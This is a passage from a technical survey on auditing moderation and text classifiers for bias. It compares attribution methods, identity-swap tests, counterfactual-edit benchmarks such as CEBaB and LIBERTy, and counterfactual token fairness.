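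One part of this test is hard to interpret. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because it doesn't target a protected group, but a classifier trained to detect any abuse is right to flag it. The Founta abuse classifier flagged 72 percent of such sentences about individuals, and most of those flags are correct given what it was trained to detect. Its response to cauliflower is a clearer mistake. Necessity should also be lower in classifiers trained on abuse than in those trained on hate, because abuse needs no protected target. This was true in five of the six comparisons, and the exception was "women" in the Davidson data.

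### Limits of the two scores

The strong result for sufficiency (0.98) is less surprising than it seems, because sufficiency and the false-alarm test measure nearly the same thing. To estimate sufficiency, the program keeps the word "Muslims" and replaces other words with neutral text. The false-alarm test also places "Muslims" in harmless text. A SHAP value, by contrast, averages the word's effect over many contexts, including hateful ones. An auditor who already has a set of harmless test sentences therefore learns little more from sufficiency. It is more useful when nobody has written such sentences for the word.

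The estimates also differ from the formulas because, to save computation, Balkır and colleagues do not check that the rest of the altered text still produces a flag before they change a word. In the invented example, changing "sick" alone leaves the flag in place, but changing it together with "Muslim" removes the flag. The formula gives "sick" a necessity of 0, but with weights of 1 and ½ for these two edits, the estimate would be ½ ÷ 1½, or one third, because it includes some of the effect of changing "Muslim".

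Something similar may have happened with "These women disgust me so much", which the Founta hate classifier flagged. The word "so" received a necessity of 0.50, although replacing it alone should make little difference. In the same sentence about Muslims, "so" received 0.02. The classifier usually still flagged that sentence when the other words changed, so there was little credit to divide among them. For sufficiency, the neutral replacements make the starting text more likely to be harmless but don't guarantee it.

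The language model's replacements also varied in quality, and they got worse as it filled more gaps. It turned "I hate [group]" into "This is a subreddit I hate", which changes the word order as well as the target. It also turned an insult into "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people", which adds a denial. If the classifier no longer flags that sentence, the denial may be the reason. Necessity depends heavily on the choice of replacement. When Balkır and colleagues used masks instead, it fell by as much as 0.35, while sufficiency changed by at most 0.01 and the overall pattern stayed the same.

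The study covers two groups and short English sentences built from templates, and each classifier was trained only once. Computing the scores also took far more work than SHAP usually does. The language model took about six hours to write 66,120 altered texts for 120 sentences.

### Word scores against identity swaps

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, which they revised in 2026. They used real comments from Civil Comments and a related Jigsaw dataset and compared word scores with what happens when one swaps the group a comment mentions. The groups were Black and white people, women and men, and Christians, Muslims and Jews. They left out comments with slurs, since a slur can be a legitimate reason for a flag. (Whether such a swap changes only the identity is a separate question.)

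They tested 16 variants of attribution, though not LIME. The models were two fine-tuned encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, and three prompted language models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. For each comment they took the identity term with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and compared that score with

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |,

where f is the probability of the verdict that the model gave to the original, and x′ is the comment with another group swapped in. IU stands for individual unfairness. In the invented example, the original scored 0.81, the Christian version 0.34 and the Jewish version 0.78. The average of the two alternatives is 0.56, so the IU is 0.25. It is larger for Christians alone, at 0.47, which the average hides.

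If word scores predict the effect of a swap, comments with high scores for identity terms should also have a high IU. Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation separately for each combination of group and verdict, then averaged the absolute values. As a result, even a method with no real relationship to IU will average slightly above 0. The figures below are for race on Civil Comments.

| Attribution method | Correlation on BERT | Correlation on Qwen3-4B |
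|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, sign ignored | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods detect biased predictions effectively. That seems fair for BERT, but on Qwen3-4B the best correlation is 0.32, so the word scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in IU. Wang and colleagues also divided 4,000 of Qwen's predictions in half by the size of the gradient for identity terms. Swaps changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 in the other half. An auditor who can check only some comments would therefore do well to start with those that have larger gradients, but couldn't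 tell from the word scores alone how large the effect would be for any one comment.

The results resemble those of the HateCheck experiment. Occlusion, the method closest to swapping the word, was the best on BERT and among the better ones on Qwen3-4B. Attention, which records how much weight the network gives each token, did as well as occlusion on BERT but fell to 0.14 on Qwen, so a method's success on one kind of model doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

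Kernel SHAP's low figures may be due to too few queries rather than to Shapley values themselves. In these experiments it took 0.14 seconds per comment on BERT, while occlusion took 0.33. Occlusion needs about one query for each token, so Kernel SHAP probably made fewer queries than there were tokens in a typical comment. A regression can't reliably estimate a separate contribution for each token from so few altered texts.

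### Size is easier to estimate than direction

Gradient methods give a separate attribution to each of the hundreds of numbers that represent a token. The "mean" versions in the table average these attributions to get a single score for the token, and the "L2" versions take their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose a token's list contained only two attributions, 3 and −3. Their mean is 0, while their L2 norm is √18, or about 4.2. Opposite effects cancel out in the mean, and small errors in either number can reverse its sign. The L2 norm ignores direction and shows only that the classifier is sensitive to the token. For plain gradients on BERT, switching from the mean to the L2 norm alone raised the correlation from 0.06 to 0.50.

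For Integrated Gradients, the mean is better justified mathematically because it preserves completeness apart from a constant factor. The L2 version doesn't, yet it predicts the effect of swaps better on both models. Part of the reason may be that IU is an absolute value, so this comparison doesn't test whether a method can distinguish group names that raise the score from those that lower it. A moderator needs that information, but an L2 score could only show her that the classifier responded strongly to "Muslim", not whether the word made a flag more likely.

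Wang and colleagues found the same pattern on the other models, on the Jigsaw data and in a separate experiment that classified the sentiment of tweets. For gender, they also measured reliance on only a few pronouns while still swapping the full list of 222 words per gender. The correlations hardly changed, which is encouraging because no auditor can list every word that reveals a person's gender.

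### Choosing the fairer of two classifiers

A platform with several trained classifiers may want the one that responds least to identity. It could conveniently pick the one with the lowest average scores for identity terms. Wang and colleagues tested this method on sets of seven versions of each encoder and four versions of each prompted model. Some versions were ordinary, and the others had undergone some form of bias reduction. For each version, they averaged the identity-term scores over up to 500 comments, then checked whether ranking the versions by this average matched ranking them by average IU on a separate test set.

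Some attribution methods did well for a particular model and group, but none did so consistently. Measuring IU directly on the first set of comments worked better, and for the prompted models it ranked the versions perfectly. It usually took less compute too, because a swap between two groups takes only one extra query.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a method can find the affected comments for one model but fail to compare models because bias reduction changes the attributions as well as the model's behaviour. A gradient of 2 in one network may go with a smaller change in the score than a gradient of 1 in another, so average gradients from different networks are not on a common scale. This matters less within a single network. Balkır's sufficiency scores avoid the problem because they measure a share of verdicts, which means the same thing for every classifier.

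The result also weakens the case for using word scores to detect bias against groups that the auditor can name. Wang's method needs a list of identity terms to select which word scores to check, and anyone with such a list can usually swap the terms and measure the effect. Word scores remain useful for words that nobody thought to list, although this experiment did not test such words. They also remain useful in training, where they can be combined with swaps.

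### Training a classifier to rely less on identity terms

Because many word scores are differentiable, a developer can add them to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + α × L_debias.

L_task measures classification errors, L_debias is the average size of the scores for identity terms, and α sets how strongly training discourages the classifier from relying on those terms. Wang and colleagues chose α based on both fairness and accuracy.

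BERT missed a different share of toxic comments about Black people than of those about white people. With Integrated Gradients, this gap fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 79.0 to 78.0 percent. In versions selected for other measures of fairness, the average effect of a swap fell from 3.6 to 2.9 points, but the gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 to more than 3 points. Other attribution methods also reduced several kinds of unfairness, usually with little loss of accuracy.

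Combining the penalty with more balanced training data lowered the effect of swaps further. For race, balancing the groups alone left an average effect of 4.50 points, penalising the gradient multiplied by the input left 1.47, and doing both left 0.01. A classifier that gave every comment the same score would also have an effect of zero, and Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the combination, so this result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

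A classifier trained to produce low word scores might learn to hide its reliance on identity terms without reducing it, and earlier researchers had deliberately trained models to do this. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated their swap test on the retrained BERT classifiers. Attention became much worse at identifying affected comments, especially after training against attention itself. Occlusion and most of the L2 scores remained reliable. An auditor should use a different attribution method from the one the developer used to train the classifier.

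### Standard faithfulness scores answer another question

If attribution methods differ so much, one might choose among them with a standard test of faithfulness. The usual tests come from ERASER, a benchmark published in 2020, and use the words that an explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words),

ERASER sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top words).

Here f is again the probability of the model's original verdict. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should change the prediction. ERASER sufficiency should be low, because the important words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

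"Sufficiency" is a confusing name because it refers to two different measures. Balkır's causal sufficiency measures a word's effect on a classifier, and a high value for "Muslims" is a warning sign. ERASER sufficiency measures the quality of an explanation, and a high value means that the explanation contains the wrong words. A tool could get an excellent (low) ERASER score by correctly reporting that a classifier flags everything that mentions Muslims.

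Wang and colleagues calculated both scores by masking between 5 and 50 percent of each comment's tokens. They found no clear link between the scores and a method's ability to predict the effect of swaps. DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through an encoder's layers, had the best scores on BERT, but its correlation with IU was only 0.40. Occlusion with the signs ignored had the best correlation, 0.66, but nearly the worst comprehensiveness, at 0.79 compared with 16.08 for DecompX.

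Rank correlations calculated for this report from their table mostly support them. A method's ability to predict swaps has a rank correlation with comprehensiveness of −0.04 on BERT and 0.56 on Qwen3-4B. Its correlation with ERASER sufficiency, counting lower values as better, is 0.21 on BERT and 0.20 on Qwen3-4B. Comprehensiveness may therefore help somewhat in choosing a method for Qwen3-4B, but it was useless for BERT, and only running the swaps could show that.

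Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the mismatch. First, the ERASER scores depend on every word in the comment, whereas bias detection depends only on how well a method scores the identity terms. Second, the ERASER scores measure the effect of masking words, while IU measures the effect of replacing one group with another. Masking a word can change the classifier's output a lot even if replacing it with a similar word hardly changes it.

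### Legal texts and the effects of debiasing

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (October 2026), El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag examined whether making a model fairer also changes how faithful its explanations are. "SCM" here stands for the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that people judge groups by warmth and competence, and not for structural causal model. The task was to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights were at issue in 11,000 court cases, so the findings apply to moderation only by analogy.

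Researchers fine-tuned LegalBERT, an encoder trained on legal documents, with an extra penalty that pushed apart its representations of opposite words related to warmth and competence. They compared it with a version fine-tuned without the penalty, over five training runs. The penalty did not make the predictions fairer. For ethnicity, the average difference in how often the model predicted a violation was 0.119 without the penalty and 0.117 with it. For gender, it was 0.149 without the penalty and 0.156 with it. Accuracy barely changed.

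The explanations became less faithful. When El Kacemi and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of tokens that SHAP ranked highest, the predicted probability moved by an average of 0.128 in the ordinary model and 0.170 in the other model, and a larger change means a less faithful explanation. The increase appeared in all five runs and also with Integrated Gradients. Pairing the same words at random produced almost the same result, so the theory about warmth and competence did not cause the increase. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that explanation scores cannot replace measuring fairness directly.

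The explanations themselves may not have become less faithful. In the ordinary model, keeping 1 percent of the tokens gave a score of 0.129 and keeping 10 percent gave 0.128. If the measure were sensitive to which words SHAP chose, keeping ten times as many should have reproduced the prediction better. The measure may mostly reflect how each model responds to a document that is almost all masks, as El Kacemi and colleagues partly acknowledge. SHAP also used only 128 altered versions of documents with up to 512 tokens. The fairness finding is weak because the researchers inferred gender and ethnicity from keywords in the text, which put 931 of the 1,000 test documents in the protected group for gender and left only 69 for comparison.

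## Do generated edits recover the true effect?

An edited comment is only an estimate of what the writer would have posted if the concept had been different, and a language model may estimate badly. Researchers nevertheless treat the edit as the correct answer when they test word scores against identity swaps. Checking the edits requires texts for which the true effect is known, or nearly known. Researchers have built two benchmarks from such texts. Generated edits had the lowest errors on one but did worse than every kind of matching on the other.

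The texts in the two benchmarks are restaurant reviews, interviews with nurses, patients' messages and CVs. Neither benchmark contains a moderation task, so everything below applies to moderation classifiers only by analogy.

### Human edits as the reference

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing one aspect of the meal and keeping everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. Five crowdworkers checked each edit, and five gave each text an overall star rating. The collection has 15,089 texts.

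The classifiers being explained predict the star rating. For each pair, the reference effect is the classifier's output for the human edit minus its output for the original. An explanation method has to estimate that difference without seeing the human edit.

Abraham and colleagues compared several established methods, including CausaLM and ConceptSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for concepts instead of words. The baseline, a crude form of matching, predicts the four aspects of every review and randomly picks an existing review with the values that the edited text should have. To measure the effect of service on the lobster review, it could pick any review that praises the food, the ambiance and the service, even one about pizza. Most of the established methods could not beat this baseline.

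### How to measure the error

A classifier gives each class a probability, so an effect is a list of changes in probability, one for each class. Error distance compares the estimated list with the reference list in three ways. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them. The cosine distance depends only on their directions, and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The norm difference is the difference between their overall sizes. Later studies report the average of the three, and lower is better.

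If we treat the score of the invented post about traffic as the probability of a violation, changing the religion has an effect of (−0.47, +0.47) on the classes "violation" and "no violation". A method that estimates (−0.30, +0.30) gets the direction right but underestimates the size. Its L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.24 and its cosine distance is 0, so its average error is 0.16. The average error rises to 1.11 for a method that estimates (+0.47, −0.47), which has the right size but the wrong direction.

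### Language models do best on restaurant reviews

Gat and colleagues used the human edits to test the two approaches they had proposed, editing with a language model and matching with a specially trained encoder. The five models they explained were three encoders fine-tuned on the reviews and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which they only prompted for a rating. The errors below are averages over all five models and 24 kinds of change.

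| Method | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned editor (T5) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The generated edits had only slightly more than half the error of the best matches. Averaging over ten texts reduced the error of every method, but the edits were still more accurate than the matches.

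Matching's errors came mainly from a lack of suitable reviews. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the archive, the trained encoder usually found them, and its error fell to 0.09. This only tested the encoder, since an archive would not normally contain the exact counterfactual of every text.

T5 was the best editor, ahead of ChatGPT, a much larger language model. Gat and colleagues had trained T5 on pairs of original reviews and human edits from the same collection, so it had learned to edit the way the crowdworkers did. Because the benchmark also uses human edits as its reference texts, its results cannot show whether T5 estimated effects more accurately or was only better at matching those edits.

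Restaurant reviews are also an easy case. They are short, and in the benchmark's causal graph none of the four aspects influences another. The direct and total effects are therefore the same, so an editor is right to change one aspect and leave the rest alone.

### Texts written from known equations

Toker and colleagues replaced the human edits with structural counterfactuals. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, generates each pair of texts as follows:

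1. The researchers draw a causal graph of the concepts and write an equation for each.
2. A program draws random noise and computes the concepts' values in order, causes before effects. It records the noise.
3. It picks a persona and a template at random. The persona supplies incidental details, such as a hobby or a story about the family. The template supplies a structure, usually taken from a real text. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, helped to prepare both.
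4. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes the text from the concept values, the persona and the template.
5. To make the counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recomputes everything that depends on it, using the recorded noise. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always chooses the most probable next word. If it chose words at random, the two texts could differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the concept, and nobody could hold those random choices fixed. But at temperature zero the same values would always produce the same bland text, so the personas and templates restore some variety.

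| Dataset | Text | The model predicts | Concepts that can change | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | risk of verbal or physical violence | 7, including gender, race and department | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | patient's post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | personal statement | quality of the applicant | 8, including gender, race and education | 998 |

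The texts average 311 to 351 words. Thirteen annotators found them fluent and coherent, and gave the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5 for reading like the same person writing in a parallel world.

An equation from the CV dataset shows how this reference differs from a human edit. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its value is

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise,

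rounded to the nearest level. The concepts are coded as numbers, with 0 for Black, 1 for ages 33 to 44, 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Suppose a Black woman of 40 has a noise value of 0.8. Her education is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man, it would be 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The structural counterfactual of her CV therefore changes both the gender and the degree. A second woman of the same race and age, with a noise value of 0.4, would have a bachelor's degree either way.

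(The equation is a stylised assumption. Toker and colleagues say that their graphs are plausible simplifications and need not match the real world, because the aim is to find out what influences a classifier.)

The two women's CVs don't show this difference, so a language model asked to change the gender can only guess, as can any other method that sees only the text. By this equation, about three in ten such women would have gained a master's degree. The best estimate for an individual CV is an average over the two possibilities, so a perfect score on LIBERTy is impossible.

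### A score for getting the order right

LIBERTy also introduces a measure of order-faithfulness for single texts. For one text and two concept changes, it checks whether the method orders the two effects correctly for each class. The score is the share of classes with the correct order, averaged over texts and pairs of changes.

In the invented post, changing the religion lowers the score by 0.47 and replacing "sick" lowers it by 0.19. A method that estimates 0.30 and 0.25 gets full marks because it ranks the two effects correctly, even though both numbers are wrong, while one that estimates 0.10 and 0.15 gets no marks because it reverses their order.

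Toker and colleagues do not give the score expected from guessing. If the estimates never tie, a random order matches the true order half the time, so chance is 0.5. But under the definition, a tie counts as a miss unless the true effects are also equal, so a method that always reported "no effect" would score close to 0. A score below 0.5 can therefore come from many ties as well as from wrong rankings.

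### The result reverses

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa (an encoder), T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5, and they prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits. The methods could learn from 500 texts, none of which were counterfactuals.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
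| Matching on predicted probabilities of concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of sentences | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an encoder not fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease dataset only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The order of the methods is the reverse of that for restaurant reviews, but the errors are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and Toker and colleagues did not test random matches.

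The erasure method LEACE is a little closer to the edits than it appears in the table, because it ran only on the disease dataset and the three fine-tuned models. On the same models and texts, the edits had an average error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, almost the same as LEACE's 0.46. Fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79.

The edits' overall order-faithfulness was 0.49, about what guessing would give, but this averages 0.56 for the three fine-tuned models and 0.38 for the two prompted models. The lowest score was 0.10, for Llama's diagnoses. Guessing would rarely score that low, and the edits probably didn't reverse nearly every ranking, so ties are a more plausible cause. A prompted model that is almost certain of its answer may give the same probabilities before and after a small edit, whereas a match is a different text and will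 usually change them at least slightly. Toker and colleagues do not report how many ties occurred. On the three fine-tuned models alone, the edits still scored well below fine-tuned matching (0.56 against 0.81).

Generated edits had a lower error than matching in some cases. When GPT-4o judged CVs, the edits had an error of 0.43, compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching, although matching ranked the effects slightly better (0.65 against 0.60). On the nurses' interviews, edits had a lower error than matching based on general similarity.

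### Did the edits miss the consequences of a change?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the choice of reference. They argue that generated edits score well on restaurant reviews because they resemble the human edits they are compared with, since both people and language models change as little as possible when they edit a review. LIBERTy instead compares a generated edit with what the text-generating process would have produced, which an editor doesn't know. T5's success fits this explanation, because it was trained on the crowdworkers' own edits.

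An edit could depart from that process in two ways. It could miss the consequences of a change, such as the master's degree in the example above, or it could change the right concepts but word them differently than the process would have.

Failing to change the concepts that an edited concept affects is unlikely to be the main problem. In the disease dataset, light sensitivity and nasal congestion can each affect headache, but the other five symptoms influence no other concept. Removing a patient's dizziness should therefore leave every other concept unchanged, as a minimal edit does. Yet edits did worse on this dataset than on the other two, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36.

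Matching on predicted concept values compares texts that have the same values for all the other concepts, so it also ignores how changing one concept affects the others. For example, it matches a woman with a bachelor's degree to men with bachelor's degrees. It still had a lower error than the edits and ranked the effects much better.

The comparison of prompts supports the same conclusion. On CVs, for the fine-tuned models, an instruction to hold the confounders fixed gave an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.55. Adding a list of the mediators that might need to change gave 0.57 and 0.54. The list therefore didn't help, though Gemini may have had information about what could change without having any about how often. Toker and colleagues call the prompt with mediators the best and use it in their main experiments, but in their own results a prompt that lists all the concepts did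 slightly better, with 0.54 and 0.58. The choice of prompt made little difference to the comparison with fine-tuned matching, which had an error of 0.28 for the same models and task.

### GPT-4o changes more than the concept

Differences in wording seem a better explanation. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, and changing one concept can alter unrelated sentences. In a CV that Toker and colleagues print, the only intended change is from a low to a medium socioeconomic background, but the new version also adds that the applicant has led teams. A classifier that rates applicants might well respond to that addition.

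LIBERTy counts such a change as part of the concept's true effect because it results from the intervention, with the persona, template and noise all unchanged. But the change also reflects GPT-4o's writing habits, and there is no reason to expect Gemini's edits of the original to reproduce them. Matches have an advantage here because GPT-4o wrote them too. If GPT-4o tends to credit applicants from a medium background with leadership, the matched CVs will show the same tendency.

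A direct test would be to have people edit LIBERTy's texts. If their edits missed the reference effects as badly as Gemini's did, the problem would be editing itself. If they came much closer, it would be Gemini. Toker and colleagues had annotators rate the pairs of texts but did not ask them to write edits.

### Other explanations

The texts are synthetic, but an earlier experiment by Gat and colleagues makes it doubtful that edits simply fail on synthetic text. They took tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, and had GPT-4 rewrite 70 percent of them to suggest the writer's age, gender or job. GPT-4 also wrote the reference edits. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. Matching was at a disadvantage because the matches had to come from tweets on other subjects. Still, the edits did well on largely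 synthetic text when the reference was also an edit.

Another possible explanation is that the classifiers reacted to a change of style. Toker and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on GPT-4o's prose, so Gemini's sentences may have been unfamiliar to them. If so, the edits should have compared better with matching on Llama and GPT-4o, which had no such training, but they compared worse. On order-faithfulness, edits trailed matching by general sentence similarity by 0.10 for DeBERTa and 0.18 for GPT-4o. Ties may account for part of that difference, so the evidence against this explanation is not conclusive.

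The comparison also slightly favoured matching, because Toker and colleagues averaged three matches for each text but describe no averaging for edits. On restaurant reviews, going from one edit to ten reduced ChatGPT's error by only 0.02 or 0.03, so the difference in averaging can't explain a gap of 0.21.

The best matching method also varied in accuracy across models and datasets. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same labels as the models being explained, and one of those models is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching on general similarity did nearly as well (0.53). A platform explaining a large prompted moderator would probably get results closer to those for GPT-4o. On restaurant reviews, matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the star ratings was no better than choosing at random, with an error of 0.66.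 Such an encoder may favour reviews with the same rating as the original, which would hide the effect being measured.

LIBERTy also removes matching's greatest weakness, the risk that a hidden variable biases the matches. Its personas and templates are chosen independently of the concepts, and every confounder is a labelled concept in the graph. A real forum's archive might contain hidden confounders.

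### What remains of the theorem

LIBERTy found that matching, which uses existing texts, ranked the effects better than Gemini's edits did. This is compatible with the theorem of Gat and colleagues, which favours counterfactuals over observed data. The theorem's guarantee for edits holds only if their errors average out to zero, and the errors in Gemini's edits apparently did not. Its case against observed data also requires a hidden confounder, which LIBERTy's design rules out.

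The theorem concerns averages, so the most relevant results come from Toker and colleagues' ranking of concepts by the overall size of their effects across all texts. A random ranking would again score about 0.5.

| Dataset | Edits | Fine-tuned matching |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Disease detection | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| CV screening | 0.60 | 0.78 |

If the edits' errors averaged out, these rankings should have been much better than those for single texts. The score did rise on the nurses' interviews, from 0.58 to 0.77, but the rankings stayed near chance on the disease dataset. Small samples can't fully explain this, because matching used the same texts. The edits must have shifted the scores consistently in some direction.

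### What carries over to moderation

How much this should worry an auditor depends on which effect she wants to measure. LIBERTy measures total effects, which include the effects of everything else that changes when GPT-4o rewrites the text. The edits' poor scores therefore don't show that a careful edit gets the direct effect wrong, and the direct effect is the one she needs to check whether a classifier treats two groups unequally. The scores are a stronger warning for an auditor who wants to know how flags would change if people wrote about a different group, because that depends on how people write about that group. The edits may get this wrong and still look convincing.

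The specific numbers should not be generalized. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o date from 2024, and a newer model might edit much better, although no model can infer noise that has left no trace in the text.

Small effects may also be hard to recover. Changing the gender in a CV changed GPT-4o's probabilities by 0.21, summed across all classes, and DeBERTa's by 0.43. Toker and colleagues suspect that developers have trained commercial models to ignore demographic details, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-4o also responded less than DeBERTa to education, which developers had no reason to make it ignore, and in the nurses' interviews it responded to race more strongly than any other model did. If a moderation model responds only weakly to identity, an estimation error of the size seen here could hide a real effect or produce a false one.

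A version of LIBERTy for moderation would need a causal graph of a forum, such as the invented one with topic, dialect, group and hostility. It should hide some of the confounders from the explanation methods, so that matching is tested under realistic conditions. It should also report direct and total effects separately, and include human edits of the same texts as a second reference, so that researchers can tell whether a method fails against one reference or both. Using several language models to write the texts would show how much the results depend on which model is used.

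The hardest part of building a moderation benchmark may be getting a language model to write the posts. Annotators found nearly all the intended concept values in the interviews and the patients' messages, but only 84.7 percent in the CVs. Toker and colleagues think this is probably because language models filter socially sensitive content. A moderation benchmark would need realistic threats and slurs, in short posts full of slang and misspellings. If the generator softened the hostile posts, the reference effects would be wrong.

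## Can an identity be changed while all else stays the same?

The most common test of bias replaces one group's name in a text with another's and compares the classifier's scores. An auditor can run it without waiting for a moderation benchmark. Its weakness is that it assumes the two texts differ only in the group they mention.

### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the swap into a formal requirement. Take a list of identity terms. For a comment x, let Φ(x) be the set of comments one can make by exchanging a term in x for another term on the list, wherever it occurs. A classifier f has counterfactual token fairness, within a tolerance ε, if

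|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every comment x and every x′ in Φ(x).

To measure how far a classifier falls short, they average the differences:

gap(x) = average over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|.

The invented complaint about traffic scores 0.81 with "Muslim", 0.34 with "Christian" and 0.78 with "Jewish". The differences are 0.47 and 0.03, so the gap is 0.25. (Wang's measure of individual unfairness gives the same figure here, but it averages the scores first, so an increase for one group can cancel a decrease for another.)

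Garg and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on Wikipedia comments and tested them on comments from another forum. They used 50 identity terms and kept some out of training. The ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They tried three remedies. "Blindness" replaces every listed term with the same placeholder before the text reaches the classifier. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped. Logit pairing adds a penalty during training whenever a comment and its swapped version get different scores.

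The table gives each classifier's score for the same short sentence, "Some people are …", completed with four different words.

| Classifier | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness has a gap of zero for the listed terms by design, but at a threshold of 0.50 it flags the harmless sentence about straight people, which the ordinary classifier did not flag. A classifier with a small gap treats the names alike, but it can still misclassify the sentences that contain them. "Christian" was one of the terms kept out of training, so the placeholder did not replace it, and changing "Muslim" to "Christian" still removes the flag.

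Logit pairing did better. With the strongest penalty, the average gap on harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002, and the classifier separated toxic from harmless comments about as well as before. For terms kept out of training, however, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076, so most of the improvement was specific to the terms used in training.

Passing the swap test also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. With the same penalty, the average difference between groups in the share of harmless comments correctly passed fell from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112. The two kinds of test can give different results because people write different things about different groups, and a swap puts each name into sentences where it may rarely appear.

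### When the scores ought to differ

Some swaps change whether a text is hateful. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. In their example, people use "That's so gay" as an insult but rarely use "That's so straight" that way. Replacing "black power" with "white power" can also make a harmless text hateful.

Stereotypes have the same effect. "Of course he's good with money, he's Jewish" repeats an old slander, while the same sentence about a Methodist is puzzling. Words that a group has reclaimed also have this effect. "I'm gay, and you queers are my family" is affectionate, but if "straight" replaces "gay", the speaker becomes an outsider using the word "queers", and some readers will hear an insult. A classifier that gave both versions the same score would miss this difference in meaning.

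The formal definition can accommodate this by leaving asymmetric pairs out of Φ(x), but somebody has to identify them. As a rule of thumb, Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that people had labelled non-toxic. Most swaps should leave a harmless comment harmless, whereas a toxic comment may be toxic only because of the group it names. They acknowledge that the rule fails to exclude some asymmetric cases, including "black power".

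Ignoring the exception makes a classifier miss toxic comments. The ordinary classifier caught 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the one with the strongest pairing penalty missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem, because training still made the network represent the different identity terms in nearly the same way, so it treated them alike in toxic comments too.

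### Rewriting the comment instead of swapping a word

Swapping one word can produce nonsense even when the pair is symmetric, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church". Garg and colleagues limited their measurements to comments of at most ten tokens, where swaps more often make sense. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the approach to texts with several identity words, which must change together.

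Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, had a language model rewrite the whole comment, and used the results to probe Perspective. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Take comments of 10 to 45 words from Civil Comments that clearly refer to a group and that at most 10 percent of annotators found toxic.
2. Give each one to LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, with an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and collect up to 16 rewrites.
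3. Discard rewrites that stray too far from the original or still seem to mention the group, and keep the highest-ranked one that remains.
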